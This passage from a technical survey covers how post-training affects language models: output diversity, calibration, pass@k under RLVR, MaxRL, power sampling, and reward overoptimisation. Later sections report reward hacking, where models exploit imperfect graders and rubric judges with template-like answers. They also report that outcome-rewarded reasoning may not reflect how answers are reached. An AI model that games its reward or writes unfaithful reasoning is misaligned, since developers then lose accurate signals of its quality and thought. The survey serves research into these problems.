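| Task | One answer per prompt | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for probabilities produced most of the gain in variety for poems and stories, but for jokes, asking for a plain list worked nearly as well. These results show that the trained model can still produce much of the missing variety, but not that typicality bias caused the loss, because the same prompt might work whatever the cause.

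Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training cannot solve the problem on their own, but the only such change they tested was switching off reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt, including one with an instruction to be a poet who avoids clichés. All five raised variety as measured by embeddings. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers they could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so better prompts may spread answers more evenly over existing ideas without adding many new ones.

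### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% should be correct. The probability can be implied, as the chance that the model produces that answer, or stated, as when the model writes that it is 70% sure. A common measure of calibration error sorts $N$ answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

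$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, its error is 0.20.

Likelihood training encourages calibration, because its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the data. Training on reward can destroy calibration even when the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose a model cannot tell certain questions apart and gives the three possible answers probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, which match how often each is right. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average rewards are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target gives the first answer a probability of 99.8%. The chance that a sampled answer is correct rises from 54% to 70%, but the model is now nearly certain to give an answer that is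 right only 70% of the time.

The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports that pretrained models are often well calibrated and that RLHF models may lose this calibration. GPT-4 was an early example, and *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's 2023 report on it as evidence that preference training can harm calibration. More recently, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* links entropy collapse to unreliable confidence, though its evidence comes from models trained on checkable answers.

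*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that when a prompt called for a choice among equally likely options, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases the preferred option's log-probability exceeded the alternative's by more than 14, or odds of over a million to one. Sampling at a temperature of 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one. The paper attributes this to post-training for instruction following, which can include supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF.

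A model's stated probabilities can therefore be more informative than the frequencies of its answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities, the average stated distribution was close to the states' frequencies in a large body of pretraining text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. The model could still describe a varied distribution, but showing that it can identify its wrong answers would require comparing its stated confidence with its accuracy.

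### When variety is useful

A base model can appear very diverse partly because many of its answers are bad. When a question has one right answer, a model can lose variety simply by making fewer mistakes. On a set of school mathematics problems, Olmo's base model was right on 56% of attempts and Think on 93%, although both solved nearly all the problems at least once in 16 attempts. When Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers alone, 38% of the loss remained on short programming problems, so most of it came from removing wrong programs. On instructions with checkable requirements, 83% remained, so most of the loss was a narrowing of acceptable answers. They also cite *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) for the finding that preference-tuned models keep more variety among high-quality outputs.

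In creative work, a loss of variety may harm readers as a group rather than individual writers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites an experiment in which AI assistance improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. Variety also matters for opinions, because a model that always gives the same view cannot represent people who disagree. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, Think's answers had 78% less variety than the base model's. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* raises the same concern about research that uses models in place of human subjects, where the aim is to reproduce differences between people.

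Variety also matters when one model writes training data for another. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 competition mathematics questions, added worked solutions from another model, and trained three small Qwen models on them. Before this training, the Qwen models averaged 32.8% on mathematics benchmarks. Their average fell to 30.6% when the questions came from ordinary prompting, but rose to 37.5% when they came from the best version of Verbalized Sampling.

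### Diverse Preference Optimization

Lanchantin and colleagues try to preserve variety during preference training by changing which answers the model learns from. Ordinary DPO often pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) uses the same loss but selects the pairs differently:

1. The model writes a pool of answers to a prompt, and a reward model or a rule scores them.
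2. A threshold $\rho$ defines a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. With $\rho = 30\%$, each group covers 30% of the range between the lowest and highest scores.
3. The program chooses the most unusual answer in the high-scoring group and rejects the most common answer in the low-scoring group.

The program can measure how unusual an answer is by its probability under the model, by how often its words appear in the pool, or by prompting another model.

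Lanchantin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invent characters, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. Before further training, it named more than one character in ten Astrid. The researchers generated 10,000 characters per model and measured variety as the number of different values divided by the number of valid outputs. Averaged over the three attributes, the figure was 8.5% after DPO on freshly generated answers and 54.1% after DivPO trained the same way. The DivPO outputs also scored slightly higher for quality on a separate reward model. The original Llama scored 24.1%, but fewer than half its outputs were valid. A smaller sample tends to contain a smaller share of repeats, so this figure probably overstates the original model's variety.

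In a second test, the models listed five words for a story with a given title. With $\rho = 30\%$, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's but scored 6.4% lower on quality. When Llama turned the lists into full stories, a higher $\rho$ again made the results more varied but lower in quality. At $\rho = 50\%$, the stories scored below those from the original model's lists.

Like GX-Chen and colleagues' adjusted rewards, DivPO can favour a rare answer that exploits the grader. In the four-answer example, with a 30% threshold and rarity measured by probability, it would choose D. It would still choose D if the grader lowered D's reward to 0.8, below C's 0.9, because D is rarer. With those rewards, ordinary DPO would choose C, the best answer.

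## Training on checkable answers: new solutions or sharper old ones

When a program can check answers, variety is directly useful because someone can draw many attempts and keep one that passes. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. Pass@k has become the main evidence in a dispute over what RLVR does to a model. Some researchers argue that RLVR only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, which they call sharpening. Others argue that it lets the model solve problems it could not solve before.

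### Pass@k and crossing curves

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The pass@k of a whole benchmark is the average over its problems, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Drawing exactly $k$ attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random choice of $k$ would include at least one of them:

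$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If two out of eight attempts are correct, for example, the estimate of pass@4 is $1 - 15/70$, or 79%.

Suppose a benchmark has two problems. A base model solves the first with probability 0.30 and the second with probability 0.05. After RL, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.

| Attempts | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 47.3% | 50.0% |
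| 5 | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 77.8% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 98.1% | 50.0% |

The trained model is well ahead on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at five attempts. The trained model cannot exceed 50% with any number of attempts because it can no longer solve the second problem.

A real experiment could not confirm that the second probability is exactly zero. If 128 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, because the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts when none succeed. A claim that a model cannot solve a problem therefore means that the model did not solve it within some number of attempts.

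### What happens to trained models at many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The mathematics tests used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion, and versions of these that other groups had trained with RL. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on mathematics with images showed the same pattern, although the starting models in those tests had already been fine-tuned.

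Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on those problems and 821 new ones from the same collection.

| GRPO steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
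| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, the first 150 training steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4, even though the model was still improving quickly on its training problems.

Yue and colleagues' shorter runs don't fully support their claim that base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark. On MATH500, an easier set of problems, the model trained for 150 steps still led at 256 attempts, with 97.2% against the base model's 96.2%. On the 821 new problems, models trained with three of the six RL algorithms they tried scored at least as high as the base model at 256 attempts.

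In their results, training falls far short of its target. With a right-or-wrong reward and a very weak KL penalty, the target is the base model with its wrong answers removed, which would solve on the first attempt any problem that the base model ever solves. That would be at least 69% of the new problems, whereas GRPO reached 28%. Adding a weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.001$) left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Loss of entropy explained only part of the decline, since raising the trained model's temperature to match the base model's entropy recovered only a little of the lost coverage.

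Yue and colleagues listed the problems each model solved on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems that year. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Of about fifty programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one its starting model had missed.

Lucky guesses may account for some of the base model's successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, and read the solutions to the hardest remaining ones. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model did for four of six. Guessing inflates both models' scores,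 but it doesn't seem to explain the crossing, which also appeared in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is very unlikely.

Yue and colleagues go further and claim that all the trained model's lines of reasoning already exist in the base model, partly because the base model predicted the trained model's solutions well, as measured by perplexity. That test used only two problems, and perplexity averages over tokens, so it can hide a few very unlikely choices. For example, a solution of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9 under the base model, has a perplexity of 1.11. If ten of those tokens instead had a probability of 0.001, the perplexity would rise only to 1.19, but the solution would be more than $10^{29}$ times less likely.

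### Evidence that RL can add solutions

NVIDIA's ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning, 2025) ran RLVR for far longer. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the extra steps could expand the range of reasoning problems a model solves, but that performance stalled or began to fall after thousands of steps. The expansion conflicts with the table above, where more steps lowered pass@256, though 450 steps may be too few to show the effect. Such an expansion would show that RL can help on problems where the base model nearly always fails, but not that the base model could never solve them, since any test stops after some number of attempts.

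NVIDIA's next method, BroRL, samples more answers to each prompt during training. When Yue and colleagues made the same change, going from 8 to 32 answers per prompt, pass@k improved slightly at high $k$, but the base model still scored higher.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a way that sharpening could produce new abilities. Suppose a problem has five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem $0.3^5$, or 0.24%, of the time. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem $0.7^5$, or 17%, of the time. More than doubling the success rate on each step therefore makes a full solution about 70 times as likely.

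Wang and colleagues tested this with artificial algebra, so that models could not have memorised the answers in pretraining. One of the four systems used the moves of a Rubik's cube. They trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with GRPO on 12,800 single-operation exercises, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations. A model's success on the longer problems correlated with the product of its success rates on the individual steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. On some problems, the success rate rose from below 2.3%, which the researchers treat as inability, to above 12.5%, which they treat as ability. Training also made the models worse at some individual operations, because the objective rewards only average performance.

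These models never saw longer problems in training, so RL could not have reinforced complete solutions to them. That makes the result stronger than a rise in accuracy on the kind of problem used for training. But whether the ability is new depends on how many attempts the base model gets. With a 0.24% chance of success per attempt, it would have a 27% chance of solving the five-step problem within 128 attempts and a 91% chance within 1,000. With twenty steps, its chance per attempt would fall to about one in 29 billion, compared with about one in 1,250 for the trained model. No realistic amount of sampling would find that solution from the base model, even though the base model can do every step. The calculation assumes that steps succeed independently, which is less true of models that notice and correct their own mistakes.

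RL has a harder time with problems that the model never solves in training, because a group with no correct answer gives GRPO nothing to reinforce. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, add outside help at this point. Each of their three rounds has the following stages:

1. The model attempts every problem 256 times, and the researchers sort the problems by how many attempts it needed.
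2. A teacher writes worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the model can solve. Ten of them took the model more than 32 attempts, and it failed the other ten within 256. The model trains on these solutions by supervised fine-tuning.
3. GRPO then trains the model on problems of a suitable difficulty, so that it produces the new kinds of solution more reliably.

Cai and colleagues tested five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families on AIME and MATH500. The method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models solved problems that they had previously failed in 256 attempts, but this does not show that RL discovered the solutions, because the teacher supplied worked examples. Yue and colleagues similarly found that a Qwen model fine-tuned on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek R1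 beat its base model at every number of attempts they measured.

### Power sampling: sharpening without training

If RL only sharpens a model, then sampling from a sharpened version of the base model should give the same improvement without any training. Karan and Du tested this with the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole answer to a power $\alpha$ and rescales:

$$\pi_\alpha(y) \propto p(y)^\alpha$$

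Lowering the temperature of each token does not achieve this, as the example with two-token answers showed. The difference could matter in reasoning, where one wrong step can leave a model with only poor ways to continue.

Nobody can sample from the power distribution directly, because rescaling requires a sum over all possible answers. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two probabilities. The model writes a block of text. The program picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything from there, and decides whether to keep the new version. It repeats this several times before moving to the next block. If the base model itself does the rewriting, the program accepts the new ending with probability:

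$$\min\left\{1, \left(\frac{p(\text{new ending})}{p(\text{old ending})}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right\}$$

The program always accepts a new ending if the model assigns it a higher probability than the current one. With $\alpha = 4$, it accepts an ending half as likely as the current one only an eighth of the time. After enough repetitions, the accepted texts follow the power distribution.

Power sampling needs no grader, so its success depends on whether the base model's most likely answers are good. In the four-answer example, $\alpha = 4$ would raise the share of A, the common but mediocre answer, from 60% to 94%, and average true worth would fall from 0.35 to 0.22. This setting has the same target distribution as RL with a KL penalty when the reward is the base model's own log-probability for the answer and $\beta = 1/3$.

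Karan and Du tested power sampling on two Qwen2.5 models and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. They report that it nearly matched GRPO on MATH500 and could beat it on programming and general chat, which were outside GRPO's training. Its outputs were also more varied than GRPO's, and its pass@k over many attempts was much higher. The repeated rewriting makes the method slow, but *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler for the same distribution that processes many samples in parallel and runs 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy.

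Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) got much weaker results from power sampling in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They used the original sampler with $\alpha = 4$ on two newer Qwen3 base models and a small Llama model, and compared it with GRPO-trained versions of the same models. On MATH500, power sampling improved accuracy by 2.4 to 3.5 points, which was 18% to 27% of the gain from RL. Their ordinary samples already used a temperature of 0.6, which may have left less room for power sampling to improve accuracy.

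On AIME, which is harder, power sampling gave no consistent gain. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Searches for the most probable text failed in much the same way. Sharpening can therefore explain part of the gain on easier problems, but in these tests it did not explain the gain on hard ones.

### A few decisions the base model would not make

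Zhang and colleagues then looked for the smallest change to the base model's output that would reproduce the gain. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base and its RL-trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. At each step, the program compared the two models' most probable next tokens. If the tokens matched, it sampled the next token from the base model. If they differed, it used the trained model's choice. About 96% of the text came from the base model.

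| Method | Accuracy on one attempt | Share of RL's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Same start, with the base model's top token wherever the models differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| RL model's top token wherever the models differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| RL model | 19.3% | 100% |

Forcing the base model to open with "Alright", as the trained model nearly always did, recovered about a third of the gain, probably by directing it towards a slower, more careful kind of solution that it had seen in training. The choices after the opening mattered more, and choosing the base model's most probable token at those points gave only a small part of the benefit. The trained model also wrote "Wait" about six times per response, while the base model rarely wrote it. Zhang and colleagues tried fixed rules for inserting such words, but these did not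 reproduce the gain.

The share of changed tokens understates the trained model's influence, because the base model continues from each borrowed token. The combined responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,500 and nearly double the base model's 3,200. A response of that length contains roughly 250 borrowed tokens. If the base model had a 0.3 probability of choosing each one, it would make all 250 choices about once in $10^{131}$ responses. This shows how a base model could give every individual choice a reasonable probability and still almost never write like the trained model. The figure does not measure how rare a correct solution is, because many of the choices must be unimportant.

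The combination also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the RL model solved 61.4%. Zhang and colleagues also tried taking some complete responses from the base model and the rest from the RL model, in proportions that matched the combination's accuracy on one attempt. That mixture solved 61.45%, so the advantage came from combining the models within each response. The method is useful mainly for diagnosis, because it runs both models at every step. It shows that most of RL's gain in accuracy is possible without all of its loss of variety.

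### MaxRL: likelihood training on success

In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue that RL's objective causes some of the damage to pass@k. Ordinary RL with a right-or-wrong reward maximises the chance of success $p$, averaged over problems. Their method, MaxRL, aims to maximise the average of $\log p$, the log-likelihood of a correct answer.

In the two-problem example, ordinary RL ranks success chances of 0.90 and 0 above chances of 0.60 and 0.10, because their average is higher (0.45 versus 0.35). The logarithmic objective ranks the second pair higher, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no improvement on one problem can make up for a zero chance of solving the other.

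The link with pass@k comes from a standard series for the logarithm:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Since $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that all $k$ attempts fail, it equals $1 - \text{pass@}k$. Taking the gradient of both sides gives:

$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla\, \text{pass@}k$$

The gradient of the log of the success chance $p$ is the sum of the gradients of pass@k over every $k$, each weighted by $1/k$. Ordinary RL keeps only the first term, pass@1. The formula holds because the gradient of pass@k is $k(1-p)^{k-1}\nabla p$. Dividing this by $k$ and summing over $k$ gives a geometric series equal to $\nabla p / p$, the gradient of $\log p$.

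The factor of $1/p$ gives hard problems much more weight, but estimating the full series would require sampling infinitely many answers. Tajwar and colleagues instead draw $N$ answers and average the gradients of the log-probabilities of the correct ones. They prove that the expected value of this estimate is the sum of the first $N$ terms of the series. REINFORCE divides the sum of the same gradients by $N$, so a problem with few correct answers has little influence. The table gives the weight each method puts on $\nabla p$, with GRPO's calculated for large groups.

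| Success chance | Ordinary RL | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 answers | Exact log objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 4.6 | 11.2 | 20 |
| 30% | 1 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Unlike GRPO, MaxRL gives extra weight only to hard problems. Drawing more answers per problem reduces noise in the gradient of pass@1 in ordinary RL, but in MaxRL it adds terms for pass@k at higher $k$, which brings the objective closer to likelihood.

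Tajwar and colleagues tested this on image classification, where they could also run exact likelihood training. Ordinary RL made almost no progress from a low starting accuracy, even with 1,024 samples per image. MaxRL came close to exact likelihood training when it had enough samples. They then trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO with a single attempt per problem, and it improved pass@k over both GRPO and the base model in seven of eight comparisons. MaxRL also needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts than GRPO to reach the same coverage, if a perfect checker picks out the correct ones.

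These results suggest that RLVR need not lower pass@k. They are consistent with the argument that the target itself doesn't cause the drop, since a model certain to solve every problem would be optimal under both objectives. The objectives differ in which problems they favour during training and in what a limited model gives up. With MaxRL, the model still learns nothing from a problem when every sampled answer fails. MaxRL also depends only on the total chance of success, so it doesn't directly reward keeping several different solutions to the same problem. And if the only passing answer to a hard problem is a wrong one that the checker accepts, MaxRL gives it the same extra weight as it would a correct answer.

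### Whether the written reasoning affects the answer

Pass@k and most RLVR rewards score only the final answer. A developer may also want the written reasoning to show how the model reached that answer, but these rewards don't require it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether RLVR produces such reasoning anyway.

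They measured two properties. Causal importance is how much the answer depends on the reasoning. To measure it, they cut the reasoning off after each token and recorded the probability $p_k$ that the model then gave to its eventual answer. With $p_T$ as the probability after all $T$ tokens, the score is:

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, here between two yes-or-no distributions with those probabilities. If the model gives its answer a 90% probability before it starts reasoning and never changes it, the score is zero. If the probability is 10% throughout the first half of the reasoning and 90% throughout the second, the score is about 0.18.

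Reasoning is sufficient if it identifies the answer on its own. To test this, the researchers deleted the answer from the reasoning and had another model, GPT-4o mini, answer from what remained, once with the original question and once without the question. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the two answers agree. The test is lenient because reasoning with missing steps can still pass.

Yu and colleagues used RLVR to train an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation. Accuracy improved, but causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which means the answer was largely determined before the model wrote the reasoning. On a matrix manipulation task, for example, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results. Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably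 only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

Cutting reasoning short puts a model in an unusual situation, which could distort the first measure. But Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer directly, without reasoning, and it did about as well or better on the tasks where both measures had ended low. The model therefore didn't need the reasoning to learn the right answers on those tasks. AIME appears to be different, since changing 4% of the tokens there nearly doubled the base model's accuracy. A model may depend on written steps only when a problem is too hard to solve without them.

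Yu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on a small number of good reasoning examples before RL raised both measures, and that they kept rising during RL. Adding the two measures to the reward also raised them, without any examples or loss of accuracy. But this second method trains the model on the same measures the researchers used to judge it, so only a separate test could confirm that the reasoning had become a better guide to how the model reaches its answers.

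## When the reward is an imperfect measure: overoptimisation and reward hacking

Training on reward improves a model only while higher-scoring answers are also better. In the four-answer example, where the grader is wrong only about D, we can see when training stops helping by listing the average true worth of answers alongside the target for each strength of the KL penalty.

| β | KL from reference | Average reward | Average true worth |
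|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.12 | 1.86 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.10 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 2.70 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

As the penalty weakens, the average reward keeps rising, but true worth peaks at about 0.69 and then falls. Once β is below about 0.038, the target is worse than the starting model.

The formula for the target explains the turn. Let $f(y)$ be any property of an answer, such as its true worth or its length. The average of $f$ under the target changes with $1/\beta$ at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward:

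$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(f, r)$$

The covariance is positive when answers with more reward also tend to have more of the property. At first, A, B and C hold 99% of the probability, and the grader scores all three correctly, so true worth rises. Once A and B have nearly disappeared, the main difference left is between C and D, and the one with the higher reward has the lower worth. The covariance is then negative, and true worth falls. Checking a grader on the starting model's answers therefore cannot show that it will stay reliable, because training changes the answers being graded.

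### The first measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). To avoid the cost of human judgements, they replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true worth of an answer. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each smaller reward model, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold reward.

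They wrote the results in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. With the gold reward set to zero at the start, two curves fitted the data:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \log d)$$

In each curve, the first coefficient gives the early gain and the second the strength of the later decline. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the best-of-n peak at $d = a/2b$ and the RL peak at $\log d = a'/b' - 1$. If the curves held far enough, best-of-n would lose its whole gain at twice its peak distance, and RL at about 2.7 times its own. The RL formula fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula was better tested than the RL one. Gao and colleagues chose it using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

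Larger reward models and more preference data weakened the decline. A larger policy made little difference, since models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. RL moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other. A KL penalty in RL did not improve the gold reward at any given divergence. It only made training settle earlier, with much the same effect as stopping the run early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

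Random error in the reward is not enough to explain the decline. Suppose the reward equals true worth plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores one unit higher is then better by half a unit on average, so the model improves less than its reward does, but it never gets worse. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

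### What later work has added

True worth often rises and then falls as optimisation continues, but an imperfect reward need not cause this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a grader that adds the same constant to every answer's true worth. Its scores are all wrong, but it still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the answers it scores highest does no harm. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true worth can improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the errors relate to the answers that score well.

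Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

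$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The data limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and give no information about the rest. The best of many normal draws exceeds the average by an amount that grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

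Aouad and colleagues trained Qwen3 reward models on 600 to 300,000 preferences supplied by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. For the smallest model, the best true reward that best-of-n could reach closely followed the square root of $\log M$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992. Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 0.990, while growth in proportion to $M$ fitted badly, at 0.571. The results are therefore strong evidence of very slow growth, but weaker evidence for the square root specifically. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model and did not train a policy with RL. Their theorem also explains why true reward reaches a ceiling, not why it declines. In their model, a grader that made ideal use of the comparisons would give each answer its expected true reward, so optimising harder against it would never lower the average true reward.

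In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the decline in full RL training with a newer kind of reward. For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, developers now often write a list of criteria, called a rubric, for each prompt and have a language model judge which criteria an answer meets. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GRPO. Every 20 steps, the training judge, GPT-4o mini, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions.

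Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. The stronger judge can make mistakes too, but a constant bias could not make its score fall while the other rose. Late in training, the answers also became more uniform and template-like, which suggests the model had found formats that satisfied many criteria at once.

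Their remedy is to remove a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that no single criterion is rewarded every time. For the science model, removing about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over the last 200 steps from 50.4% to 57.4%. The model still overoptimised, but less. Its peak score was about the same, and the subsequent fall shrank from 21.5 points to 16.4.

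Another remedy is to collect new judgements during training. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing a run into $k$ rounds, each with a fresh reward model, would add $b' d \log k$ to the final gold reward if their coefficients stayed the same. Each doubling of $k$ adds the same amount, so later rounds help less. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites later work by Wolf and colleagues that found diminishing gains of this kind. It also reports a similar decline for DPO at large KL divergences.

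### Errors that a KL penalty cannot contain

A KL penalty limits how much a model can gain from a grader's mistakes only if very large mistakes are very rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as true worth plus an error and examine how often the error is extreme. If the error has a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the chance that it exceeds $t$ falls at least exponentially as $t$ grows, whereas with a heavy-tailed distribution that chance falls more slowly than any exponential.

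Suppose a policy matches the reference model most of the time but occasionally produces an answer whose reward is far too high. An error of 100 in one answer out of 10 adds about 10 to the average reward, as does an error of 10,000 in one answer out of 1,000. The table gives the KL divergence of such policies from the reference model when the error in the reference model's answers exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ (heavy-tailed) or $e^{-t}$ (light-tailed).

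| Size of error | How often the policy produces it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the divergence shrinks towards zero while the reward stays high. The divergence comes only from making rare answers more likely, and under a heavy tail they are not rare enough for this to add much. Kwa and colleagues prove that the reward can then be arbitrarily high at any KL divergence above zero, with true worth hardly better than the reference model's. With the light tail, the same gain in reward requires about 10 units of divergence each time. If the error is also independent of true worth, and true worth has a light tail but no upper limit, then weakening the penalty enough makes the average true worth arbitrarily large.

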